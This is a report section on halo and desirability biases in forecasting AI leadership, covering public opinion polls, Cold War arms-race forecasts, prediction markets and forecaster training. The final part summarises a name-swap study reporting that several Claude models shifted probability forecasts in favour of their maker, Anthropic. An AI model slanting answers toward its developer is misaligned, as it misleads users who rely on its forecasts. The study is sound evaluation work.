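Sine and colleagues describe how this could happen with inventions. A university that sells more licences because of its prestige earns more money, and in one of their analyses, each additional $1 million of licensing income was associated with 6.6% more licences the following year. They also suggest that buyers may rationally prefer a prestigious university's invention because the name will help them raise money and bring a product to market. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process in science, where well-known researchers get more credit than unknown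 ones for work of the same quality.

In AI, this argument is strongest for researchers and computing power. An admired laboratory can attract researchers who would otherwise work for a rival, and confident investors can pay for its chips. Customers matter less directly, because their payments speed up research only if the laboratory spends the money on it. A good reputation could also slow a laboratory down if the laboratory holds back a model to protect that reputation.

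The studies of analysts can separate this kind of real benefit from bias, because the growth companies achieved already includes any help from their reputations. If admiration brought the most favoured tenth better staff and more customers, that help is part of the 11% a year by which their earnings grew. Analysts had forecast 39%, which was 28 points too high however much reputation helped. These studies can't show how much of the 11% was due to reputation, because the favoured companies also differed from the others in age, size and industry.

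The licensing study can't show whether buyers overrated prestigious universities' inventions or whether the prestige itself made the inventions more valuable to buyers, because either would increase licence sales. Rosenzweig's cases and the Fortune ratings concern how people come to admire a company, so they don't show whether the admiration later helped it.

A forecaster can solve part of the problem by counting what a laboratory's reputation has brought it. If the reputation helps by attracting researchers and money for chips, a forecast that already counts the laboratory's researchers and chips includes most of the benefit, and people's admiration is little reason to raise the forecast further.

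## Surveys on which country leads in AI

Most people who answer opinion polls about AI have probably never compared an American model with a Chinese one, so they have to rely more on general impressions than stock analysts and patent buyers, who study the things they judge. This leaves more room for a halo effect. Two large surveys on which country was ahead came out in June 2026, with opposite results for Americans.

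### What Public First found in 15 countries

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI capability and innovation. In 11 of the countries, more people put China ahead than put the United States ahead (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). The poll covered Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States among advanced economies, and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam among emerging ones (GZERO Media, 2026). Public First did not poll people in China.

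The four exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States, according to Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, which gives figures for five countries.

| Country | China ahead | US ahead | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| France | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| United States | 24% | 51% | 25% |

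The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that clear majorities in the 11 countries chose China, which is wrong for at least the first four countries in the table. China had the largest share in those four, but more than half of respondents chose the United States or neither.

American companies had the most capable models at the time, and Chinese developers were some months behind. If "ahead" means having the best model, more people in those 11 countries gave the wrong answer than the right one. But they may have taken "ahead" to mean something else, such as leading in cheap models or factory robots.

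### Trust and perceived capability

Public First also asked people whose models they trusted, and they trusted models from their own country most. For the other comparisons, Public First used net trust, the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan ranked first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8.

The United States lost the capability question in most countries even though people trusted its models more, which suggests that they did not simply assume the models they trusted more were also more capable. The pattern looks more like the compensation effect, though people can distrust a country's models without thinking its people cold. The two answers may also be largely unrelated. People may have read about good, cheap Chinese models and also worry about where their data go. More than three-quarters of those polled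 wanted their data kept in their own country.

The poll did not survey people in China, which could have lowered China's score. But if Public First weighted the 15 countries equally and Chinese respondents had given Chinese models a net score of +60, including them would have raised China's average only from −8 to about −4.

A low score can also mean that few people have heard of a product. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), based on a survey in six countries, attributes low trust in most AI brands mainly to low awareness. Low awareness explains China's score less well, because The Next Web reports that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

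Trust in a country's models is also a narrow kind of good impression. People can trust their own country's models but have little trust in its government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure of any country, compared with an average of 54%.

General opinion of the two countries is more consistent with a halo effect. Michigan Public (2026) reported that people in 25 of 36 countries and territories viewed China more favourably than the United States, while people in only six viewed the United States more favourably. Canada and Mexico were among the 25, and both also put China ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) shows that views of China have improved and views of the United States have worsened across 20 countries surveyed every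 year since 2023. A Canadian who has come to dislike the United States may therefore rate its technology lower, but still not want a Chinese company to hold their medical records.

### What country averages hide

National averages can't show whether the people who trust China are the same people who think it is ahead. In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 60 might trust American models more, 40 might trust Chinese models more, and 60 might say that China is ahead. At least three very different patterns could produce those totals.

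| Pattern among individuals | Say China is ahead, of the 40 who trust China more | Say China is ahead, of the 60 who trust the US more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and perceived capability go together | 36 (90%) | 24 (40%) | 60 |
| No link | 24 (60%) | 36 (60%) | 60 |
| They go in opposite directions | 12 (30%) | 48 (80%) | 60 |

A strong halo effect would look like the first row, and compensation would look like the third. A newspaper that printed only the totals would report in all three cases that people trust America but think China is winning.

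If 60 out of 100 respondents trust the United States more and 60 say China is ahead, at least 20 must do both. Some people therefore separate the two judgements, so trust can't be the only influence on respondents' views of capability, though it could still be a large one.

One survey that did compare individuals, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2025), asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI. In every surveyed country outside the United States, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI well. A halo effect would produce this link. But regulating AI well depends partly on a government's intentions, and someone who likes a country may have good reasons to think well of its intentions. The finding also does not show how capable people thought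 American models were.

In the 2025 poll, at least half of the people in India, Nigeria, Indonesia and South Africa trusted the United States to regulate AI. In the poll a year later, India was the only one of these four countries where respondents put the United States ahead on capability.

### Pew's survey of Americans

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Three times as many thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was.

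| Group | China more advanced | US more advanced | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 14% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 36% | 16% | 20% | 28% |
| Don't use them | 36% | 9% | 16% | 38% |

Differences between groups may reflect desirability bias. 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats, and Republicans were also more likely to think it did lead. Men were more likely than women to hold both views. But a Republican president was in office and had promised American dominance in AI, so Republicans may have been giving him credit, or Democrats withholding it. Any bias was also too weak to put the United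 States ahead even among Republicans, many more of whom named China.

Knowledge could explain some of the differences. Chatbot users, who have mostly used American chatbots, were less often unsure than non-users and more often named the United States. But the same share of both groups put China ahead.

### Why the two polls disagree

Public First found that 51% of Americans put their own country ahead in AI, while Pew found 12%. The 39-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Public First surveyed an average of 1,200 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and Pew's margin is smaller.

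The polls offered different answer options. The Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire let people say that the United States and China were "about equally advanced" or that they were not sure. It also randomized the order of the first two answers so that neither country gained from being listed first. In the Public First poll, the shares of Americans who chose the United States, China or "don't know" add up to 100%, which suggests that the poll had no option for a tie. If so, many people who would have said "equal" may have picked their own country.

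The "equal" option can't be the whole explanation. If Pew had dropped it, the 36% who chose China would presumably still have done so, and some of the others would have joined them. China's share should therefore have been higher without that option, but it was 24% in the Public First poll.

The samples may also have differed, but Pew's figures suggest that this matters little here. Pew recruits its panel mainly by drawing home addresses at random, while commercial pollsters usually question volunteers from online panels, who probably use AI more than most people do. Among Pew's respondents who had used chatbots, 16% put the United States ahead, as did 17% of Republicans and 18% of men. Online volunteers would have to be unusual in some other way for 51% of them to do so.

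The remaining explanations are the wording and the surrounding questions. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI, which may bring to mind high-speed trains and humanoid robots as much as chatbots. Public First reportedly asked about capability and innovation, and Americans may think their country is good at innovation. Public First also asked about trust in different countries' models. If those questions came first, they could have reminded Americans that ChatGPT is American. In Public First's February poll for the news outlet Politico, most Americans also said that the United States led China in AI, which makes a fluke in the June sample less likely.

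A pollster could test how much the wording matters by giving each version of the question to a random half of one sample. Until someone does, neither 51% nor 12% is a reliable estimate of the share of Americans who think their country leads. The 39-point difference is far larger than the gaps between parties or sexes that commentators might want to explain by a halo effect.

### Own-country preference

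Americans already doubted their country's lead in AI in 2018. That year, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford University, surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report published in 2019. GovAI randomly assigned each person to rate the AI research of either the United States or China against that of other industrialised countries. Ten per cent of those asked about the United States called it the best in the world, and 7% of those asked about China said the same. But 45% rated China above average, compared with 36% for the United States. Nobody had to choose between the two countries, so respondents had less reason to favour their own out of patriotism.

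People do favour their own country when pollsters ask about power in general. The Asia Business Daily's *NATO Allies Increasingly See China as More Trustworthy Than Trump's America* reports the results of the February poll for Politico, which covered more than 2,000 people in each of five countries. Pollsters asked them which country would be the world's leading power in ten years, and whether China or "the United States under President Trump" was more reliable to depend on.

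| Country | More reliable: China | More reliable: US | Leading power in ten years: China | Leading power in ten years: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 57% | 23% | 49% | 35% |
| Germany | 40% | 24% | 51% | 33% |
| France | 34% | 25% | 48% | 36% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 34% | 45% | 41% |
| United States | – | – | 29% | 63% |

Americans and Germans were forecasting the same event, yet Americans were almost twice as likely to pick the United States. The two groups must have had different information, or given different weight to what they wanted or admired. The poll can't show which explanation is right, or which group was more biased.

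In each of the four allied countries, people favoured the same country on reliability and expected power, whereas the June results for trust and capability favoured different countries. But if people had forecast power directly from reliability, Canadians would have favoured China most strongly in the forecast, because they favoured it by 34 points on reliability, the largest gap of the four. Germans favoured it more in the forecast, with a reliability gap of only 16 points. Four countries are too few to say much for or against a link.

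### From the present lead to future speed

The ten-year question asks for a forecast, but of overall power rather than AI. The June surveys asked only about the level of AI at the time, so someone who told Pew that the United States was more advanced may still have expected China to overtake it. Neither survey can show whether admiring a country makes people expect faster progress from it.

A better survey would ask how far ahead each country is now and, separately, how likely it is that the most capable model at the end of 2028 will be Chinese. Asking for a likelihood instead of a winner should also reduce desirability bias. A suitable format is the one GovAI used in 2018 for global risks such as natural disasters, which offers seven probability bands, from under 5% to over 95%, and an "I don't know" option (*Appendix B*).

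Analysing individuals' answers would then show which row of the invented country's table is closest to the truth. With about 1,200 people in each country, Public First probably has enough answers to detect a 10-point difference in perceived capability between people who trust Chinese models and people who don't. The comparison would need to control for how closely people follow AI news and for their general opinion of China, since either could affect both answers.

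Even a strong link between trust and forecasts could run the other way, with people trusting a country's models because they believe the models are good. Pollsters could distinguish the two directions by questioning the same people repeatedly. If people whose opinion of the United States fell one year lowered their forecasts of its AI progress the next, while the measured gap between countries stayed the same, a halo effect would be a more likely explanation than new information about AI.

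## Past forecasts of who would lead, compared with outcomes

Few forecasts of who will lead in AI can be checked against outcomes so far, but older arms races offer some help. In the 1940s and 1950s, American scientists and officials forecast how quickly hostile countries would build nuclear weapons, bombers and missiles. They had strong feelings about these countries and eventually learned what the countries had been doing.

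### Forecasts about hostile countries

| What Americans expected or feared | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany would build the first atomic bomb | 1939–45 | Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942 |
| The Soviet Union would test its first atomic bomb around mid-1953, and no earlier than mid-1950 | 1948–49 | It tested one on 29 August 1949 |
| The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers | 1954–57 | It had about 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93 |
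| The Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960–61 | 1958 | It had four in 1961 |

Americans overestimated the rival in three of these cases and underestimated it in one. A horn effect should have made them underrate the Soviet Union every time, yet they expected its first bomb later than it came and its missiles sooner than they came. These cases are famous because the forecasts were badly wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

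The fear of a German atomic bomb came partly from admiration for German science. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, both refugees from the Nazis, wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked on American nuclear war plans, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Germans had been the first to split a heavy atom, so there seemed to the scientists no reason why Germany shouldn't stay ahead.

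The Allied scientists who feared a German bomb showed something close to a halo effect, because they treated Germany's brilliant physics as strong evidence that it would succeed in a huge industrial project. German officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and raw materials elsewhere. Secrecy kept the Allied scientists from learning this. Their fear could still have been reasonable, since even a 10% chance of a Nazi bomb might have justified the American project.

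Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb erred in the other direction. In December 1947, American intelligence agencies doubted that it would have one before 1953, according to a document held by the National Security Archive. By July 1948, they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. A CIA history records that analysts last repeated this projection on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, ten months before the supposed earliest date.

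Missing information explains this error best. In Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts admitted that they couldn't determine the project's exact status. They had heard that Soviet leaders were seriously disturbed by a lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which was a fair reason to expect a later date. They didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American programme. One report in Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a rumoured nuclear plant, based on the word of someone who had returned from the area.

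Secrecy and low priority both contributed to this ignorance. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet security was exceptionally tight, and that CIA analysts were so preoccupied with Soviet intentions that nuclear work became marginal. Fear does not explain the error well, because the estimates kept dating the Soviet bomb too late even while some senior officials worried about an "atomic Pearl Harbor". A horn effect from a low opinion of Soviet industry may have contributed, but the surviving reasons for the estimates concern the bomb project itself.

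The missile forecasts followed conspicuous Soviet successes in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, while two American missile tests failed. By 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles within about three years, and thousands later in the 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories made missiles "like sausages". In 1961 a new American estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about 40 American ones.

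Being first to test a missile is evidence of technical skill, but weak evidence of how many missiles a country will build. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more and had chosen not to. The forecasters assumed that a country bent on world conquest would build as many as it could, and they seem to have relied on fear where they lacked evidence. A halo effect from Sputnik may have made the assumption easier to believe.

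In both the German and the missile cases, the forecasters were most wrong about what the rival had decided to do. Soviet leaders made the same kind of mistake in the 1970s. The United States had closed its biological weapons programme, but they assumed it was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons, and built the largest such programme in history. Someone who fears that a country will win the AI race should therefore ask separately whether it could catch up and whether it is committing the money and chips to do so.

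### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Forecasts about Chinese AI have also followed conspicuous successes. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that slightly outscored OpenAI's o1 on several tests, including a set of software problems called SWE-bench Verified (49.2% to 48.9%). Traders then put the chance that a Chinese model would rank first at over 40%. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reports that the figure had fallen to about 2% by late December 2025.

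Comparing R1 with o1 made the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI look smaller than it was. OpenAI had already announced, but not released, a stronger model, o3, which scored 71.7% on the same test according to Epoch AI, about 22 points above R1. Traders who reacted to R1 may have given too much weight to its result against o1 and too little to o3. But a price of 40% still implied a 60% chance that the event would not happen, and such prices also fall as a deadline approaches. The rise and fall resemble stock analysts' overreaction to good news but don't prove that traders overreacted.

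A firmer forecast was the annual State of AI Report's 2025 prediction that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard within a year. In State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), its authors scored this as a "hit". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had reached first place in July 2026 on Arena's WebDev board, which ranks models on building websites. (Arena is the current name of LMArena.)

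The score is generous, because the State of AI Report's page about the prediction set a stricter test. It ruled out narrow subtasks and required the lead to last through routine updates. The 2026 verdict describes Kimi's win as a lead on one task leaderboard, not overall supremacy. By the stricter test, the prediction failed, or at best came partly true.

Later measurements don't show how narrowly the forecast missed, because the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model quadrupled when Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index. A forecast that the gap would almost close could look right or wrong depending on the version. To avoid this, forecasters need to name the exact leaderboard in advance and have someone else score their forecasts.

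The State of AI Report publishes its whole forecasting record. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Eight of the 69 predicted that a particular company would make a research advance. Three of these came true, all about Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which already had a strong record. One about Google and quantum computing came partly true. The other four, about Apple, Facebook, Anthropic and a large DeepMind model, failed.

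The Anthropic prediction shows how much the deadline matters. In 2021, the report's authors predicted that within a year Anthropic would publish work good enough to make it a "third pole" of research into human-level AI. They scored the prediction a miss in 2022. By November 2026, Anthropic had the top model on one of the main indexes. The authors had picked a company that would do well, but they expected its success too soon.

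None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration or compute a Brier score. Being wrong about an outcome the forecaster thought 55% likely would be a much smaller error than being wrong about one they thought nearly certain.

Forecasters have predicted overall AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the result was 82%.

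Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion, even though most of these forecasters expected AI to outperform humans at every task within about 15 years. High expectations of a technology therefore don't always produce forecasts that are too high. But the survey had no question about which company would lead, so its results can't show whether these forecasters favoured companies they admired.

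### Markets on the best AI model

Prediction markets provide probabilities for who will lead. Each month, traders on the Polymarket exchange bet on which company will have the best AI model at month's end. A contract on the winning company pays a dollar, so a price of 74 cents can be read as a probability of about 74%.

"Best" here means first on Arena's text leaderboard, which is based on which answers users prefer. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains that a Polymarket contract covers any eligible model from a company, whereas Kalshi, a rival exchange, lists named models. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so all its contracts for those months lost.

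When Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025, traders expected OpenAI to win. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, they briefly gave xAI a 35% chance, more than either OpenAI or Google. They raised Google's chance above 91% after it released Gemini 3 late in the year, and Google won.

In late December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Google won in January, but Anthropic won every month from February to September, including March and June. The two forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 from giving Google a 50% chance each time. Google won again in October, and on 24 November traders gave it a 97% chance of winning in November.

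The traders may have overrated Google because it had just had an excellent year, or they may have been right about the odds and unlucky. If the prices were correct and the two results were independent, Google would have lost both about 9% of the time (0.26 × 0.35). If a loss in March always meant a loss in June, that figure would be 26%.

The second figure is probably closer, because the results were far from independent. Kalshi's records show that the thinking version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first at the end of March, April, May and June. A trader who didn't foresee that model's lead lost both bets. The two failures are therefore better evidence that traders were surprised by one model than that they habitually overrate Google.

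DeFi Rate lists 15 monthly winners from August 2025 to October 2026, but the leader changed only twice, so adding more months provides less evidence than it seems to. The table shows how often the company that was first in one month was also first some months later.

| Months later | Pairs of months compared | Same company first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Three | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six | 9 | 2 (22%) |

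In this short period, predicting that the current leader would still lead worked well one month ahead and poorly six months ahead. That would make the 65% chance traders gave Google in December of leading at the end of June look much too high. But the traders couldn't have seen these results at the time, and the table depends on just two changes of leader.

Suppose traders habitually give favourites a 70% chance when the true chance is 60%. A researcher would need about 170 independent markets to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. If the leader changes only once or twice a year, monthly markets on one leaderboard would take many decades to provide 170 independent ones.

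Even proof that traders overpriced Google wouldn't show that admiration was the cause. They could have extrapolated from its recent success, owned its shares, or noticed it more than its rivals.

Some prediction markets about AI may also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to anyone's reputation. Kubinec notes that in the same month, traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by another company by the end of 2026, and OpenAI a 29% chance. He thought these figures implausible for two of the world's most valuable private companies.

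### How the prices of favourites and outsiders usually err

Much larger studies of prediction markets show which errors are common. The best-known is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely winners and too little for likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. They defined longshots as contracts costing under 10 cents and favourites as contracts costing at least 90 cents, then calculated what buyers would have earned by holding them until the market settled.

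| How the study counted | Average return on longshots | Average return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

Bets on longshots lost money when each contract was weighted equally, but made money when each event was weighted equally. An event, such as which company has the best AI model in June, can have a separate contract for each company. If one company wins, the contracts on all the others lose, so a researcher who counts each contract as an independent result will greatly overstate the evidence.

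In the technology category, with every contract counted equally, bets on longshots lost 20.7% and bets on favourites gained 0.8%. The loss on longshots could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 36%. This suggests that traders sometimes overpay for outsiders in AI races, such as a small laboratory that might produce the best model.

The error matters more to gamblers than to forecasters. With every dollar weighted equally, gamblers lost 19.3% on longshots, but prices overstated the probability of winning by only 0.23 percentage points. That implies an average price of about 1.2 cents for contracts that paid out about 1% of the time. The estimate is so uncertain that the true error could be zero.

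Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a related pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices more than a month before the result tended to be too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied. Le measured this with a slope, which is 1 when prices are spread out correctly and higher when they are too close to 50%:

log-odds of the true chance = slope × log-odds of the price

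The average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. Multiplying the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.32 raises Google's 74% for March to about 80% and its 65% for June to about 69%. This formula leaves out any general tilt towards yes or no.

On this evidence, traders would normally have been too cautious about a favourite like Google. Google's two losses go against that pattern, which is another reason not to generalise from them. But the correction may not apply to AI, because Le's categories didn't include technology and the slopes more than a month ahead varied from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports.

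### Announced targets

AI companies often announce what they intend to achieve and by when, and outsiders must decide how much to believe. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a small-scale version of this problem on Manifold, a play-money prediction market where users can post questions about their own goals for others to bet on, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?"

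The researchers compared 6,150 of these markets with markets on outside events such as elections. People achieved the outcome they had named 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, while the gap for outside events was 0.9 points. When the price was between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points for personal goals and 1.2 points for outside events. People achieved personal goals priced at 50% about 39% of the time.

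Traders other than the person with the goal caused much of the error. Prices were too high even when that person had never traded. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. On the first day, traders lowered prices for outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They lowered prices for personal goals by only 0.8 points, although people achieved fewer than half of them.

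Traders did lower the price when the question named something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill, and these markets weren't overpriced. Traders may have shared the person's hopes, a form of desirability bias, or they may have treated the stated goal as evidence because they had little else to go on. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Traders who had dealt with the person before were about as likely as strangers to buy the winning side, which gives little support to the idea that personal liking caused the error.

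When a laboratory announces a target, outsiders are in a similar position, because they know the plan but not how the work is going. The study suggests starting from how often similar targets have been met, and lowering the forecast if it mainly reflects the announcement. But a forecaster shouldn't simply subtract 9 points, because a company has more resources than a person trying to go to the gym and a reputation to lose, and it may choose an easy target or deliberately exaggerate.

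When Chen and colleagues used earlier results to correct later prices for the average error, Brier scores improved by only 1.5%. The main problem was that the prices didn't distinguish well between people who would succeed and people who would fail. The person whose goal was being forecast supplied 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, mostly late on, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. For AI companies, inside information such as METR's data from Anthropic may therefore improve a forecast more than a general correction for optimism.

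The favourite–longshot studies suggest a different adjustment. If a market gives a company a 3% chance of meeting a very ambitious target, the true chance may be slightly lower, and if it gives a 95% chance of meeting a modest one, the true chance may be slightly higher. Between those extremes, the Manifold study implies lowering the forecast, while Le's implies moving it further from 50%, so they disagree on whether to raise or lower a forecast of 70%. Nobody has tested which is right for AI companies.

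Forecasts of dates can also be too early because of the way forecasters earn their rewards. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, considered questions such as whether something will happen by a deadline. If it happens early, forecasters get their scores at once. If it doesn't, they have to wait. Those who prefer a quick reward will therefore care more about being right if the event comes early, and can gain by reporting too high a probability:

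reported probability = (true probability + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

Here e is the probability that the event happens early, and r is how much more the forecaster values an early reward than a late one. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of meeting its target by the deadline, including a 20% chance of meeting it early. A forecaster who values an early reward 50% more should report (0.5 + 0.1) / 1.1, or about 55%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from a forecasting tournament. Forecasts that a laboratory will meet its target could therefore be too high even if the forecasters do not admire the laboratory.

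### Forecasters who called a surprise

People who want to know who will lead in AI may turn to someone who foresaw an earlier surprise, such as the rise of a little-known laboratory. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting such a surprise can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model of forecasting and found data consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

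Extreme successes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence will seldom predict one. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals make such predictions more often. They are therefore more likely to have correctly predicted an extreme success.

In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 small laboratories will become leaders. A careful forecaster predicts that two will lead and is right about one. A reckless forecaster picks any laboratory that gives an impressive demonstration, names 100, and is right about five.

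| | Careful forecaster | Reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories named as future leaders | 2 | 100 |
| Correct | 1 | 5 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 50% | 5% |
| Future leaders missed | 9 | 5 |

The reckless forecaster has five famous successes and the careful one has a single success, but the careful forecaster's predictions are ten times as reliable. A journalist looking for "the person who saw it coming" is more likely to find the reckless one. A halo effect could then add to this bias if readers take one correct call as proof of good judgement about everything else.

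The argument applies when people know about a forecaster's success but not the failures. A forecaster who correctly predicted one surprise and also has a good record on hundreds of ordinary questions deserves more trust. A complete list of forecasts, such as the State of AI Report's, is therefore more informative than the story of the report's early interest in Anthropic.

### Whether training improves forecasts

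The best evidence that forecasters can learn to do better comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how volunteers estimated the probability of events such as the resignation of Italy's prime minister, and how the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability.

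*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50% guess on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25.

| Year | Average Brier score without training | Average Brier score with probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
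| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but the training took less than an hour and its effect lasted for months. It covered real events, whereas most experiments on halo error used invented people and groups. Working in teams also helped. In the first year, in the middle of the period a question was open, untrained people working alone averaged 0.40 and trained people in teams averaged 0.30.

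The course taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and use statistical models. It warned them against overconfidence, favouring evidence for what they already believed, and ignoring how common an event usually is. The published descriptions don't mention the halo effect, and the researchers didn't measure whether people made more favourable forecasts for leaders or countries they admired. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the course reduced halo error.

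Some of the training should still help indirectly, because finding a comparison class is the first step in Kahneman and Tversky's correction. Chang and colleagues illustrate the value of comparison classes with Iraq, another hostile country. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By the researchers' count, only about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. Iraq's chance was surely higher, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but the analysts left no record of considering the general rate.

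In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used. Forecasts that people explained with comparison classes had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for those that cited no principle. Forecasts explained by powerful people and their preferences scored only slightly better than that, at 0.36. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so forecasts with comparison classes may have scored better because comparison classes are easier to find for easier questions.

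A researcher could test whether training reduces halo error by giving trained and untrained forecasters a name-swap test about AI companies. If it does, swapping the names should change the trained group's answers less. Better overall Brier scores wouldn't be enough to show this, because forecasters can become less overconfident about every company while still favouring the ones they like.

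## Tests of language models as forecasters of AI companies and countries

A name-swap test is easier to run on a language model than on people, because researchers don't need a separate group for each version of the question. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can give both versions to the same model thousands of times. If they change only the company's name, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the name.

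A thousand answers from one language model are more like repeated answers from one forecaster than answers from a thousand forecasters. They precisely measure how that model responds to a particular wording, but averaging them doesn't remove the model's errors. A bias in a language model isn't evidence that people share it, even though the model learned from human writing. These results matter mainly because people now ask language models for forecasts, or for facts to base their own forecasts on.

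### Whether models favour their makers

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran name-swap tests on six models from three companies. In one question, a user asked for the chance that "the AI bubble" would pop in the next five years. The user mentioned that they might invest in a company, hoping it would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A low probability would therefore be good news for the user. The researchers changed only the company's name, choosing from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The name shouldn't affect the forecast, because the question is about the whole industry.

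In the other question, the user quoted a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, who argued that they were not the way to reach AGI. The post ended with a tag for one of the same six companies. The user then asked how likely language models were to lead to AGI by about 2035, whichever company built it. Giving a high probability defends the tagged company against the criticism.

The researchers wrote each question in three ways and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of model, wording and company. The table compares answers that named the model's own maker with answers that named the other five companies, with positive numbers indicating a difference in the maker's favour.

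| Model | Maker | Shift on the bubble question (points) | Shift on the AGI question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | +6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | About 0 | About 0 |
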